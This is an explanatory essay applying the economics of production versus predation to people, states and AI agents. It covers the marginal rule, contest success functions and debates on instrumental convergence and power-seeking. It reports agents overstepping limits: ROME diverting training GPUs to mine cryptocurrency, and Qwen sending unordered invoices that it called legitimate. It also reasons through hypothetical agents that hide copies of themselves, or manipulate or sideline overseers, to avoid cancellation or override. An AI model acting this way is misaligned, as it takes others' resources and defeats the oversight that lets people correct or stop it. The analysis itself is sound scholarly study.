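# When rational agents take instead of make: how to work out whether predation pays, for people, states and AI agents

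## The choice between making and taking

One can get something by making it, or by making something else and trading for it. One can also take it from someone who has it. A farmer who grows grain and a raider who takes it after the harvest both use time, tools and thought to try to get it. Economists who study conflict treat making and taking as competing uses of the same limited effort, and work out how much of each a self-interested agent will choose. An agent here is anything that chooses among actions to get more of what it wants, such as a person, a gang, a state or, in work since 2025, an AI system.

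### Terms

Production is effort that creates goods or earns them through exchange. In these models, a fisherman who sells his catch and buys bread has produced the bread. Appropriation is effort that determines who holds goods without creating any. The obvious form is predation, which means taking, without consent, what another agent holds or has made. Defence is also appropriation, because a farmer's wall helps him keep his grain but doesn't produce more.

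Predation in this literature is a use of effort, and an agent can mix it with honest work in any proportion. *Restraining the Genuine Homo Economicus* (Skaperdas, 2003) lists Phoenicians, Venetians and Vikings among the long-distance traders who were warriors first and merchants second. People who never prey on others still take part by guarding what they own. The economist Herschel Grossman observed in *The Creation of Effective Property Rights* (2001) that everyone spends something on protecting property, while relatively few people rob or burgle.

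Production adds to the total supply of goods, while predation transfers goods and leaves fewer overall, if only because the raider could have spent that time producing. If two neighbours can each grow 100 sacks of grain a year and one spends half the year raiding, together they grow 150 sacks instead of 200. Any damage from the raids reduces the total further.

The last term is opportunity cost, which is what a unit of effort would have earned in its best other use. It is usually written w when the effort is taken away from production. A fisherman who turns pirate for a day pays for fuel, runs risks and gives up that day's fish. In a good season, w is high because he gives up a large catch. When the fishery fails, w falls, and piracy becomes more attractive to him even if its gains and risks stay the same. *Insurgents of the Sea*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, traces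 modern piracy to weak institutions and a lack of legal work in fishing. Weak institutions make taking easy, and a lack of legal work lowers w.

### The marginal rule

A rational agent shifts effort from making to taking until another unit of effort would gain no more from taking than from making. Suppose the fisherman has ten days, and each day he can either catch 20 kilos or empty other people's nets. The first day of theft brings 50 kilos, the second 30, the third 20 and the fourth 10, because he goes for the fullest nets first and the neighbours grow watchful. He gives up 20 kilos of his own catch each day he steals, so the first day of theft leaves him 30 kilos better off, the second 10 better off, the third no better or worse, and the fourth 10 worse off. He therefore steals for two or three days and fishes for the rest.

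His choice changes with how much he can catch honestly, even if his character and his neighbours' nets stay the same. If his honest catch rises to 60 kilos a day, he never steals. If it drops to 10, the third day of theft becomes clearly worth it and the fourth breaks even.

In symbols, let N be the agent's total effort, x the part it spends on taking, and T(x) what that part brings in. The agent ends up with

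w(N − x) + T(x),

and when each further unit of taking brings less than the one before, the sum is largest where T′(x) = w. (T′(x) is the gain from one more small unit of taking.) If even the first unit of taking brings less than w, the agent only produces. If the last available unit still brings more than w, it only takes.

The rule works less well when taking can't be done in small amounts. Half a burglary brings nothing, and a thief who must buy tools or study a building before the first haul has to compare whole plans rather than single hours. Grossman similarly points out that if challenging other people's claims had a large enough fixed cost, those claims would be perfectly safe even if the owners did nothing to guard them. He doubts that such costs are common enough to explain all the secure property we see.

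The sum above also leaves out the risk that others will take what the agent earns, which matters more in lawless places. In one of the standard models in *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006), all output can be seized, including the agent's own. An agent that moves a unit of effort out of production then loses only the output that unit would have produced, multiplied by the chance that it would have kept that output. Insecurity therefore makes taking more attractive, because there is more to take and less to lose by not working.

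Skaperdas draws a surprising consequence from this with two castaways. Robinson supplies fish and Xena supplies coconuts, but nothing stops Xena from taking the fish by force. Each divides effort between food and arms. The castaway whose food adds less to their joint welfare gives up less by arming, so that castaway arms more and ends up with the larger share. Under secure property, the one who contributes more gets more. Skaperdas calls the inverse relation between contribution and share without secure property a tendency, with exceptions. Still, it suggests that an agent's inclination to take depends as much on what it could otherwise earn as on its strength.

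### Why economics left the choice out, and who put it back

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth divided self-interested action according to whether the agent has the consent of the people affected. He called action with consent contract and action without it war. Vilfredo Pareto made nearly the same distinction in 1906, between producing goods and appropriating what others have produced. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, quote both men and complain that arming, stealing and defending have not been an integral part of economic models since.

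They disappeared because economists assumed that property rights are perfectly and costlessly enforced. Under that assumption, T(x) in the formula above is zero for every x, so all effort goes into production and there is no choice left to study. Skaperdas and Vaidya note that economists rarely state the assumption or even notice that they are making it. Skaperdas describes the peculiar person it implies, who will "haggle to death over price" but never simply take the goods, and who is ruthless inside what he calls a "bubble of sainthood".

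Economists have some reason to assume that property is secure. Grossman concedes that people usually do not challenge each other's claims, and that most international borders go unchallenged most of the time. The assumption is a fair approximation for explaining the price of bread in a quiet town. But Grossman treats security as something people spend resources to create, and he suspects that the most important step anyone takes to secure property is locking the door. An economist who assumes security cannot work out what happens when locks get weaker or burglars more capable. Where property is insecure, the losses are large. Skaperdas cites estimates by Hess and Pelz, meant as a lower bound, that put the direct welfare cost of conflict at 13 to 44 percent of consumption for countries like Guatemala and Ethiopia.

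The first economist to model the choice was probably the Norwegian Trygve Haavelmo, in *A Study in the Theory of Economic Evolution* (1954). He wanted to know why some regions are rich while others starve. According to *Main research areas*, a University of Oslo page on his work, he rejected explanations from natural resources or skill and looked for a model in which large inequalities arise even though people everywhere behave in about the same way. Eight pages of the book deal with dividing resources between producing and appropriating. Grossman later called them canonical and "long-neglected". Haavelmo won the Nobel prize for his statistical work, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas found no discernible impact of the conflict model.

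Others reinvented it piece by piece. In 1974, Winston Bush and Lawrence Mayer described the balance that results when everybody steals from everybody. Göran Skogh and Charles Stuart seem to have been the first to include both attack and defence, in 1982. Jack Hirshleifer and Grossman led a sustained revival from the late 1980s on. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, a 2001 collection that opens with his 1993 address to the Western Economic Association, Hirshleifer argued that conflict is as much an economic activity as trade. Robbers face scarcity, weigh what they must give up, and respond to what other people do. He added that even would-be pacifists have to "balance on the margin" between the two ways of living once aggressors are around.

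Hirshleifer knew the objection that people are less selfish than this theory assumes. Experiments had already shown subjects cooperating where pure self-interest would have led them to cheat. He was sceptical of small stakes and hypothetical choices, and his advice was that unselfishness exists but people should not rely on it. That advice reflects his temperament more than an argument, and a better reply is that the marginal rule applies whatever the agent wants. If a fisherman hates stealing, we subtract that dislike from T(x) and apply the rule to what is left.

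### Why the question arises for AI

Many writers on AI risk hold that resources help with most final goals, so a capable AI will seek them whatever its final goal is. This claim, called instrumental convergence, leaves open how the AI will get those resources.

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers a superintelligent system that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and gives no weight to human welfare. The system needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc with cash, effort or computing power, or it can steal it. Thompson expects it to choose whichever option uses fewer resources. Indifference to humans is therefore not enough to predict theft, because stealing must also use fewer resources than buying, and that depends on the setting.

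Pessimists think the setting will strongly favour theft. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a superintelligence that wants a vast number of strange things, none of which is best achieved by keeping people alive and free. Some of those wants can never be fully satisfied, so such a system would rather not share the universe with anyone. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that analyses of this kind rely on the AI being strong enough to take over very easily, by many different routes. Without that assumption, the AI has trade-offs to weigh. In the notation above, the classic argument sets T(x) so high that w hardly matters. This may turn out to be right for some future system, but it is a claim about quantities and can be examined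 as one.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) sets up a game in which an AI chooses whether to stay peaceful or seize control, and human authorities choose whether to trust it or strike first. If the AI's net incentive to confront is zero or more, conflict is the only stable outcome of the game.

Existing AI agents, programs that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves, have already done a little making and a little taking. In September 2026, an agent called Pip was writing to strangers seeking freelance work to pay its running costs; Bronsdon describes hiring it in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* (2026). In March, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that an agent named ROME had diverted processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. A team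 affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training ROME. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* quotes the team's finding that ROME had not been prompted to mine and that the behaviour was a side effect of training it to use tools. Neither case shows that the agent compared making with taking and chose the better option, as the models assume agents do.

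*7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), by the start-up Bottleneck Labs, reports a trial that comes closer to holding the goal fixed. Seven agents each got $300, a computer and 72 hours, and were told to make as much money as possible. GPT 5.6 Sol offered to repair landing pages within 48 hours. Qwen 3.8 began with free reports on strangers' code and later sent 50 invoices, $12,350 in all, for work nobody had ordered. None of the seven earned anything from a customer. One trial per model is little evidence of how often agents resort to billing for unordered work, but it does show that agents with the same goal chose different means. An operator can also restrict those means in advance. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, reprints a message he received from an agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 and was forbidden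 to forge documents or use its operator's identity.

### What does not count as predation

Hirshleifer remarks that one can win a race by running faster or by tripping the other runner. A baker who sells better bread takes customers from a rival and may ruin him, but the customers were never the rival's property, and they chose to switch. Unlike burning down the rival's oven, this is lawful competition and counts as production.

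The line between making and taking is not always clear. Skaperdas and Vaidya define conflict as costly efforts that the parties pit against each other, a definition that includes football matches. They therefore reserve the term "pure conflict" for struggles that bring no benefit to outsiders. Football entertains a crowd, and colleagues competing for a promotion may do useful work. Lawsuits and lobbying fall in between, since they can either reveal the truth or hide it. The test for predation is whether the other party consents, and consent gained by deceit doesn't count. Qwen's invoices are a borderline case because recipients were free to ignore them, but anyone who paid by mistake would have lost money and received nothing. In its reasoning, the agent called the invoices "a legitimate sales action".

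Predation also differs from harm done as a side effect. A factory that fouls a river hurts the fishermen downstream, but it would do just as well if they weren't there, whereas a pirate needs them to have caught something. The test is whether the agent would gain as much if the victim had never been there or had nothing to take. If it would, the harm is a by-product, and a cheap filter or a different site may end it. If the gain consists of the victim's goods, only changing what the agent gains or loses by taking will help. Predation doesn't require hostility. An AI that covers farmland with solar panels against the owners' will is a predator in the economic sense even if it never thinks about them.

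### A running example

Suppose an AI agent has 100 units of effort to spend. Each unit spent on paid work earns one unit of computing time (w = 1), so the agent earns 100 if it only works. Another owner has 100 units of computing time, which the agent could try to take, for instance by running its own jobs on that owner's machines. If the agent spends x units of effort on taking, it gets 100 − x from work plus whatever the attempt yields.

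Whatever the form of T(x), the agent can never take more than the 100 units that exist, so full-time predation is no better than full-time work, even when success is certain. Combining the two can bring more than work alone. If 10 units of effort were enough to capture 40 units of computing time, the agent would finish with 90 + 40 = 130. Full-time predation could also pay if paid work became scarce and w fell to 0.2. Honest work would then bring only 20, while spending all effort on an attempt that captured a quarter of the owner's stock would bring 25. In all these cases, each unit of effort moved from work to taking reduces the total by w, however the rest is divided.

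Judging such a case requires answering six questions in order. What does the agent want computing time for, and when does it have enough? How much does a given effort at taking bring in? How much will the owner spend on defence? How likely is detection, and how severe would the punishment be? How much does the agent care about later periods? What could it get by trading with the owner instead? The answers yield predictions, which then have to be compared with how people and AI agents behave.

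## Working out what the agent wants from resources

Extra computing time is worth something to an agent only if the agent has a use for it. An analysis should therefore state the agent's goal before describing how the agent might try to take it.

The agent in the earlier example earns 100 units of computing time by working, or ends up with 130 if it spends 10 units of effort on capturing 40 from another owner. We assume for now that the capture never fails. If the agent's task is to find the best chess moves it can, it might use all 130 units, since a longer search may always find something better. It gains 30 by taking. If its task is to render a film that needs exactly 60 units, it works for 60, renders the film and stops. Another 40 units would sit idle, so it gains nothing by taking.

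The film agent's want is satiable, meaning that resources beyond some amount add nothing, while the chess agent's want is insatiable. But a satiable want doesn't always keep an agent from stealing. If the film agent's pay falls to half a unit per unit of effort, full-time work brings only 50 of the 60 units it needs, whereas combining work with the theft brings 45 + 40 = 85. The agent may also care about finishing early. At the original pay, stealing 40 units and earning 20 takes 30 units of effort instead of 60, so an agent that wants to save effort has a reason to steal even if it has no use for more than 60 units. And an agent that gains nothing by taking also loses nothing by it, so if it picks at random among all the plans that get the film made, some of those plans will include theft. A very small penalty is enough to deter an agent that is indifferent in this way.

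### Risk

Most attempts at taking can fail. Suppose the only attempt available uses 50 units of effort and has an even chance of capturing all 100 of the owner's units or none. The agent ends up with either 150 units or 50, for an average of 100, the same as it would earn by working.

Whether the agent gambles depends on how it values different amounts, which economists write as a utility function u. If every unit is worth the same to it, the agent is risk-neutral and doesn't care whether it works or gambles. If each further unit is worth less than the one before, it is risk-averse. With u equal to the square root of the amount, work is worth 10 and the gamble about 9.7, so the agent gambles only if the chance of success is above roughly 57 percent.

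| What the agent wants | Work only: 100 | Reliable theft: 130 | Gamble: 150 or 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 units and no more | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds half the time |
| As much as possible, every unit worth the same | 100 | 130 | 100 on average |
| As much as possible, valued at the square root | 10 | 11.4 | 9.7 on average |
| 120 units or nothing | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds half the time |

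The agent in the last row needs 120 units. Its want is satiable, like the film agent's, but it can't get that much through honest work. It will accept terrible odds on theft, because failing leaves it no worse off than not trying. Whether an agent can satisfy its want through honest work therefore matters more than whether the want has a limit.

### The chance of being stopped

Suppose the film agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its operators will cancel the job. It has 40 units of effort left over and no other use for them. If spending them all would cut the chance of cancellation to 5 percent, it should do so. It might do something harmless, such as sending progress reports, but it might also hide a copy of the project on someone else's machines. So even an agent that needs limited resources, and would never steal computing time to do its job, may steal some to guard against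 cancellation.

### The argument for instrumental convergence

All these examples assume that we know the agent's goal. The argument for instrumental convergence is meant for cases where we don't. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm, because goal-seeking systems of any design have certain "drives" unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes Omohundro's opening example of a chess robot that resists being turned off, breaks into other machines to copy itself, and acquires resources without regard for anyone's safety, though nobody programmed it to misbehave.

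The standard argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2012 that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because they would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He also argued that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, so nobody can count on a clever system wanting what people want.

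The argument that agents will turn to predation has three steps. Resources must be useful for most goals, agents must actually pursue them, and they must do so by taking rather than earning. The catastrophic version adds a fourth step, that agents take enough to leave humanity without control of its future. Bostrom's statement covers only the first two steps.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

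*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the argument into theorems. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards discounted by a factor δ. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

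A simplified version of their example shows the method. An agent at a fork can go left to state A, where it stays for ever, or right to a room from which it can settle in either B or C. Suppose the three end states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the agent is so patient that only its final state matters. A has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so going left is best in two cases and going right is best in four.

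Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, δ) = ((1 − δ)/δ) × E[V\*(s, δ) − R(s)].

Here V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for already being there, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. The fraction in front keeps power from growing without limit as δ approaches 1. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, A has a power of 1/2. The room has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such rewards averages 2/3.

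The general result applies when one action offers a relabelled copy of another's options, and perhaps more. For any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among states favour the first action as favour the second. These models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so for most reward functions an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does best to avoid it. In Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings within reach, so most goals favour staying alive, even goals unrelated to the game's score.

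This result answers people who think the worry comes only from imagining machines as human. But each model has only one agent, and everything else is part of its surroundings, so nobody owns anything. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents will accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they write that they don't yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers other agents.

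If going right at the fork means seizing someone's machines, and the owner may respond by having the agent switched off, going right no longer guarantees more options. Computing time that the agent has earned also keeps options open, as does a good reputation with the people who pay it. The theorems imply that most agents have a reason to prefer having computing time to not having it, but they don't show that stealing it is better than buying it.

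Even when nobody owns the resources, the action that leads to more power can be the worse choice for most goals. Turner and colleagues built a small environment in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is the better choice for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. This can happen because power is an average, so a few goals that gain a lot can raise it. The theorems also cover only optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the approach to less capable decision-makers, since trained agents may be far from optimal.

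### When power helps to predict behaviour

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, starts from fewer assumptions. His agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes, and the agent's power is the range of probabilities it can give to those outcomes. If a new position widens this range in every direction, every agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent to everything will want to be there enough to accept some small risk of disaster. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might widen the range in this way, but he calls the link to resources "a bit more tenuous" because it assumes that they help with every possible end. The link fails for the film agent once it can finish the film for certain, because nothing can then improve its position.

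Often the available positions can't be ranked by how much power they give. Tarsney proves this with a construction that can be illustrated with ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any single outcome to 3 in 12, leaving the others at 1 in 12 each. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes prefers to rule out the bad one, because a good result is then certain instead of 11/12 likely. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers to raise its chance, which gives it 1/4 instead of 1/9. No ranking of the two positions by power predicts what both agents will choose. The agents that need 60 and 120 units differ in much the same way, since one mainly wants protection against bad luck and the other wants a long shot.

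The ranking problem disappears for absolute power, because an agent that had it could bring about any outcome for certain, and no agent could do better than that, whatever it wanted. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the claim is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of reaching such a position. It may be of little use for agents in a world like ours, where even the strongest have rivals and seeking power is risky and uses up resources. Even absolute power for one agent need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have any topping, which means each has absolute power over the order.

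### From useful to pursued

Many things are useful to have but not worth getting. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars would help him with his aims, but he probably won't try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. He also imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for it, because that would delay the milk. The marginal rule applies here too, with the delay weighed against the resources gained.

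Gallow then asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that in any one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or several stages, it is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards resources or survival. For example, if surviving a round of Russian roulette gives the agent another turn, it may be more likely to play than to take a safe option that ends the game, because playing leads to more choices.

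How much this tells us about resources depends on how Gallow draws the agent's desires. He draws how much it likes each possible world independently of the others. A world includes how the agent got what it has, so the agent can care about stealing for its own sake, and it is as likely to hate it as to love it. People rarely write goals like that for AI agents. "Make as much money as possible" ranks thousands of worlds by a single number and ignores how the money arrived, and more resources usually help with such a goal. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow agreed that his choice of distribution was the place to object, and asked which one his critics would use instead. It's a fair question, and I don't think anyone has a good answer for future systems. For existing ones, it would be better to look at what training produces.

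Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also argues that agents don't always pursue what would be useful to them, and adds that it matters how far they would go. Money would help him with many goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people who want money want control over humanity. An argument that AI agents will cause catastrophe has to show that they would pursue power that far, and Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show this.

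His best objection to the theorems is a thought experiment. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting of options implies that most reward functions favour going in. We could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, which is hard to believe. If one replies that a sensible agent would see the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states never mattered much, and we also learn little from counting them about whether the agent will avoid shutdown.

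Thorstad also asks why it matters what an agent would do if its rewards were shuffled. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a valid reward function, but not one he could easily have ended up with. Training, like upbringing, makes some goals far more likely than others. That criticism of counting goals seems right to me, although it doesn't tell us which goals training makes likely.

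Thorstad is optimistic about that, but his evidence here is a language model's answer to a hypothetical question, which is weak evidence of what a model will do during a task. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. During its own task, however, Qwen described its unordered invoices as legitimate.

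### The cost of human override

Clark accepts that Gallow's argument damages claims about typical goals, and tries to do without them. Nearly any goal takes time to achieve, and while the agent works, people may stop it or change its goal. Let X\* be what the agent would expect to achieve if nobody ever intervened, v the probability of an intervention, and L the average loss when one happens. The agent then expects to achieve

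X\* − vL.

If X\* is 100, v is 10 percent and L is 50, the possibility of an override lowers the agent's expected value by 5. Cutting v to 2 percent raises it by 4, whatever the agent's goal. The calculation doesn't use a distribution over goals, so Gallow's choice of distribution doesn't affect it.

The argument needs L to be positive, and most of the disagreement is about whether it is. Clark restricts the argument to agents whose goal is "settled", meaning they see no value in being corrected, since they don't think an override might reveal what they should be doing or catch their mistakes. Suppose the film agent would render the wrong version one time in five and its operators would notice. Overrides then help it finish the right film, so L can be negative and the agent has a reason to keep its operators in charge. Clark acknowledges that nobody knows how common settled agents are.

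A settled agent that truly aims at human welfare can't reach its goal by killing everyone, but it could still manipulate or sideline the few people able to stop it. If a thousand overseers look after a system that serves a billion people, and the agent adds up everyone's welfare, harm to the overseers hardly changes the total. Clark notes that this argument fails if the goal forbids manipulation outright, or if everyone is worse off under a power they can't hold to account.

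Clark's argument has limits too. An agent can respond to the risk of an override by complying, making itself indispensable, influencing its overseers or removing them, and the argument doesn't settle which it will choose. The choice depends on how much the agent stands to gain or lose from each option. If people rarely have cause to intervene, vL is small, and even a modest loss from evasion makes compliance the best choice. Clark concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. Working out when an agent expects to lose more by resisting than by accepting shutdown requires a calculation over several periods, and the result depends heavily on δ.

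Southan, Ward and Semler raise a different doubt in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent can let people change what it wants without being irrational, but their argument gives it no reason to welcome being switched off halfway through a task it still cares about. Gallow's model points the other way, because it supports keeping one's desires more strongly than anything else on Bostrom's list.

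### How a wrong description of the goal shows up

A wrong guess about an agent's goal can fit everything the agent has done so far. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. Both "open chests" and "collect keys" fit its behaviour well enough until researchers put it in a place with plenty of keys, where it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent, rewarded when few tomatoes looked dry, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

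An analyst can find such errors by changing one condition at a time. If the film agent needs only 60 units of computing time, it should stop seeking more once it is given 60 for free. If it keeps acquiring more, either its want has no limit or it is building a reserve against something, perhaps cancellation. Removing the threat of cancellation would help show which. If an agent turns down a theft that is easy, safe and profitable, it may dislike stealing. But an analyst who assumes a new dislike after each refusal could explain any behaviour, so the dislike must be inferred from one set of choices and then used to predict another.

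Sometimes no goal fits an agent's choices. For example, an agent that prefers working to stealing, stealing to begging and begging to working isn't maximising anything. Clark excludes from his argument agents with circular preferences like these and agents that have no settled preference between some options. He notes that one leading proposal for making AI accept shutdown deliberately gives the AI preferences with gaps of this second kind. Tarsney assumes in his proofs that agents maximise expected utility, but he is sceptical of the usual argument that enough optimisation must turn any system into a maximiser.

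It is unclear whether today's trained models are maximisers. Rewarding a behaviour in training makes it more common, but doesn't necessarily produce a system that wants the reward. Clark reports that Turner himself has made this point, to warn against reading his theorems as forecasts about trained systems. The seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs trial may have chosen such different means because they differed in skill, or because they had goals beyond the shared instruction. A better test would keep the amounts fixed and change the wording. If an agent takes another owner's computing time when the task is called a competition, but leaves it alone when the same task is called a shared project, a utility function over computing time alone can't explain both choices.

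## Modelling how effort spent on taking turns into gains

So far the example has assumed that 10 units of effort capture 40 units of another owner's computing time. In practice, the amount captured depends on how hard the other owner resists. Economists model this with a conflict technology, a formula that turns both sides' fighting effort into each side's chance of winning. We assume from here on that the agent is risk-neutral, so the formula can describe either a chance of winning everything or a share of the prize.

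### The ratio form

Let G₁ and G₂ be the effort that two sides put into fighting (G is for guns). In the formula that economists use most, side 1 wins with probability

p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ).

Only the ratio of the two efforts matters, so 20 units against 10 gives the same odds as 200 against 100. The exponent m measures how decisive the contest is. A side that spends twice as much as its opponent wins 59 percent of the time if m is 0.5, 67 percent if m is 1 and 89 percent if m is 3. As m approaches zero, effort stops affecting the outcome, and as m grows without limit, the side that spends more becomes certain to win. In *Anarchy*, Skaperdas (2005) suggests that m was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

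*Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes Fu and Lu's interpretation of the ratio form, which suits break-ins to computers. Each unit of effort produces one independent attempt, and the side with the best attempt wins. A side that makes twice as many attempts as its rival wins two times in three, as in the ratio form with m = 1.

The formula supplies the T(x) that the marginal rule needs. Suppose the owner of the 100 units has already put 25 units of effort into guarding them. An agent that spends x on the attack can expect to gain

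T(x) = 100 × xᵐ / (xᵐ + 25ᵐ).

With m = 1, the first unit of attack brings in almost 4 units of computing time and the twenty-fifth brings in about 1, which is what the agent could have earned by working. The agent therefore spends 25 units on the attack, gains 50 on average and ends up with 75 + 50 = 125. The table gives the agent's best attack and average final total for two levels of guarding.

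| Owner's guard | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 units | Spends 12, has 129 | Spends 25, has 125 | Spends 42, has 141 |
| 100 units | Spends 9, has 114 | Spends 0, has 100 | Spends 0, has 100 |

High decisiveness (a large m) makes a weakly guarded owner a better target and a well-guarded owner a worse one. If m is below 1, some attack is always worthwhile, however strong the guard, because the first small amount of effort raises the chance of winning very steeply. If m is exactly 1, the first unit of attack adds about 100 divided by the guard to the attacker's expected gain, so a guard of 100 is just enough to deter an agent that earns 1 per unit of work. If the agent earned half as much from work, the owner would need a guard of 200.

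When m is above 1, small attacks achieve almost nothing, and each extra unit of effort at first gains more than the one before. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, worked out where these returns stop rising. For m = 3, this happens when the attacker has spent about 79 percent as much as the defender and has a one-in-three chance of winning. Because the first efforts gain so little, an agent in such a contest has to compare whole plans, like the thief who must buy tools before the first haul.

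### Why the ratio form rules out peace

Suppose two agents both claim a block of idle computing time worth 100 units that neither clearly owns. If neither fights, the usual convention gives each 50. But if one spends a thousandth of a unit on fighting while the other spends nothing, the formula gives it all 100. Each therefore gains by fighting if the other does not, whatever the value of m.

Surrender by one side isn't stable either. An agent whose rival has given up can keep cutting its own effort and still win everything. Once its effort is close to zero, the rival can overturn the result with very little effort. Hirshleifer called this a crucial flaw of the ratio form, because countries sometimes live in peace and losers sometimes submit.

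Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that when both sides fight, stable efforts exist in which each side spends m/4 of the prize, provided m is no greater than 1. If m = 1 and the prize is 100, each side spends 25 and wins half the time, so its average gain is 50 − 25 = 25. Together, the two sides spend half the value of the prize.

Peace is impossible in this model because the formula lets a tiny effort take everything from an opponent who makes none, so the result isn't evidence about rational agents. A fixed cost of attack, the obstacle Grossman considered, would restore peace here if it were at least 50 units, the value of the other half of the block.

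### The difference form and the form with draws

Hirshleifer's alternative makes the result depend on how far one side is ahead in absolute terms:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(k(G₂ − G₁))).

Here k has the same role as m in the ratio form. Adding the same amount to both sides' effort doesn't change their chances of winning. With k = 0.04, a side that leads by 10 units has a 60 percent chance of winning, whether the efforts are 10 and 0 or 110 and 100. In the ratio form with m = 1, its chance is 100 percent in the first case and 52 percent in the second.

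Peace is possible under the difference form because the first unit of fighting effort has a limited effect. When neither side is fighting, that unit raises a side's chance of winning by about k/4, or one percentage point when k is 0.04. With a prize of 100, the expected gain is 1, the same as the effort would have earned in work, so neither side gains by starting a fight. A larger prize or lower earnings from work would make starting one worthwhile.

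One side may also submit. In Hirshleifer's example, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and k is again 0.04. The first side spends about 66 units and the second spends nothing, but the second still gets a 6.7 percent share, worth 6.7 units to it. Fighting back would cost the second side more than it could gain.

Hirshleifer recommends the ratio form for a uniform battlefield where both sides are fully informed and weapons never lose their force. He prefers the difference form where the loser has refuges, information is poor or the winner gets tired and distracted, since a side that doesn't resist may then keep something. He also argues that in battle, a force should gain most when it grows from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. The difference form fits this because it is steepest when the two sides are equal, whereas the ratio form is always steepest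 before that point. But the difference form often has no stable pair of efforts when the sides are evenly matched and the prize is large, so economists mostly avoid it.

It also fits theft badly. An agent and an owner who both spend nothing get half the prize each, which makes sense for a block of machine time in dispute but not for machines that belong to the owner. A formula that allows a draw handles this better:

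p₁ = f(G₁) / (1 + f(G₁) + f(G₂)),

where f is any function that rises with effort. The probability of a draw is 1 / (1 + f(G₁) + f(G₂)), and a draw leaves things as they were. Garfinkel and Skaperdas suggest thinking of the 1 as the strength of a third contestant, Nature, whose victory is a draw. If f(G) = G/25, an agent that spends x against an owner who does nothing succeeds with probability x / (25 + x). That is the same chance it had against a guard of 25 with m = 1, except that the obstacle is now the difficulty of the job. If f(G) = G/100, the job is hard enough that the first unit of attack only breaks even, and the agent leaves the owner alone.

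The way luck affects a fight can also guide the choice. If luck multiplies effort, so that a larger force has larger swings in luck, a suitable pattern of luck produces the ratio form. If luck adds or subtracts an amount that doesn't depend on the size of the force, it can produce the difference form. Skaperdas gave another justification for both forms in 1996. *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang, 2009) summarises the proof, in which five conditions lead to formulas of the type f(G₁) / (f(G₁) + f(G₂)). These include that more effort helps, that only effort matters and not who makes it, and that a fight between two parties doesn't depend on what a third party holds. Within that family, only the ratio form depends on the ratio of efforts, and only the difference form depends on their difference.

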